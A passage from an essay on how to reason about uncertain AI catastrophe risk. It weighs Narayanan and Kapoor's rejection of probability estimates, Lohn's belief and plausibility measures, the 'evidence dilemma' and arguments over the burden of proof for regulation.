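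This is very close to a localist argument, though they do not present it as one. They ask which facts make a probability appropriate, and find such facts for car accidents and asteroids but not for AI. The Trinity case supports their decision to consider theory separately from past cases, because the physicists had no past nuclear explosions to count but did have a sufficient theory.

Not all of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations follow from this. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The claim that they would needs its own warrant. Suspending judgment about the probability of a catastrophe also means not treating it as low.

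Another argument is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, only those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. This is a principle about the use of power, so people who agree on all the evidence about AI could still disagree about it.

Their positive advice is to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. Nobody needs a probability to choose such a policy, just as nobody needs one to choose between the tickets for "Ireland" and "Ireland or Great Britain". The advice is sound wherever such policies exist. But as the same reader pointed out, a policy that does some good when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when the risk is high.

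### Replacing one number with two

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability suits the problem badly, but he wants to measure our ignorance rather than give up on numbers. His example is a die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one and at most four of the six sides have a star, so our "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6 and its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between them reflects the three unseen sides.

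Applied to AI, this distinguishes opinions that a single probability would make look the same. Let *C* be an expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, *N* the certainty that there won't, and *I* the remaining ignorance, so that the three add up to 1. Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). The probability is 25% both for an expert with *C* = 0.25 and *N* = 0.75 and for one with *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003, even though the first claims to have no ignorance and the second admits to having almost no evidence.

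Lohn suggests that the high plausibility of a catastrophe may motivate stronger policies. Here his proposal moves from partial facts to precaution, and it has the same problem as any precautionary principle with a weak knowledge condition. The plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. For someone who knows nothing, every possible catastrophe has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, including catastrophes that might follow from the stronger policies. High plausibility is a good reason to act only if people have looked hard for evidence against the danger.

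Combining expert opinions also requires choices that the evidence may not settle. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that there will be none, while another puts these figures at 20% and 80%. One standard rule gives a catastrophe a plausibility of about 4%, and another gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. He thinks the right rule depends on facts that someone would have to find out, namely why the experts disagree and whether their evidence is independent.

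### Acting too early or waiting too long

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report collects the partial facts and points out the gaps between them, but makes no policy recommendations.

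Precaution alone cannot settle the matter, just as it could not for the town whose old and new water supplies might both be dangerous. A government needs to know something about how likely each mistake is and how easily it could correct each one.

A modest remedy can be justified on thin evidence. In 2025, for example, several developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Nobody had demonstrated the danger, but the developers had first looked for evidence against it, and adding safeguards was much less drastic than withholding the models. A demand to stop all AI research would need much stronger support.

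Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, put more weight on the danger of waiting. They argue that regulators who set too high a standard of evidence will systematically neglect some risks. They add that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation and protect industry in the disputes over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

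The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is an induction from two industries to a third. It would be warranted if companies that profit from delay and hold much of the evidence generally use doubt to put off regulation. AI companies fit at least part of this description, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they have incentives to keep important information to themselves. The comparison supports a conclusion about how regulation is likely to go wrong, but it does not show how dangerous AI is, or that any particular person who asks for better evidence is acting in bad faith.

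Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first make it easier to identify and study the risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. This is the least demanding kind of precaution. Like the town's test of its water system, it can be worthwhile whether the danger is large or small, if the studies are cheap enough and can detect the danger. It also fits Norton's advice to look for the missing fact, but his advice leaves out that private inquirers often cannot get the evidence unless a government requires companies to disclose it.

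The two papers disagree less on this point than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. The remaining dispute is about what governments may do before the evidence arrives, especially whether they may restrict development. More measurements of current models could narrow that dispute by showing which behaviours persist from one generation to the next. But they would not settle who should bear the burden of proof, or provide facts about models that developers have not yet designed.
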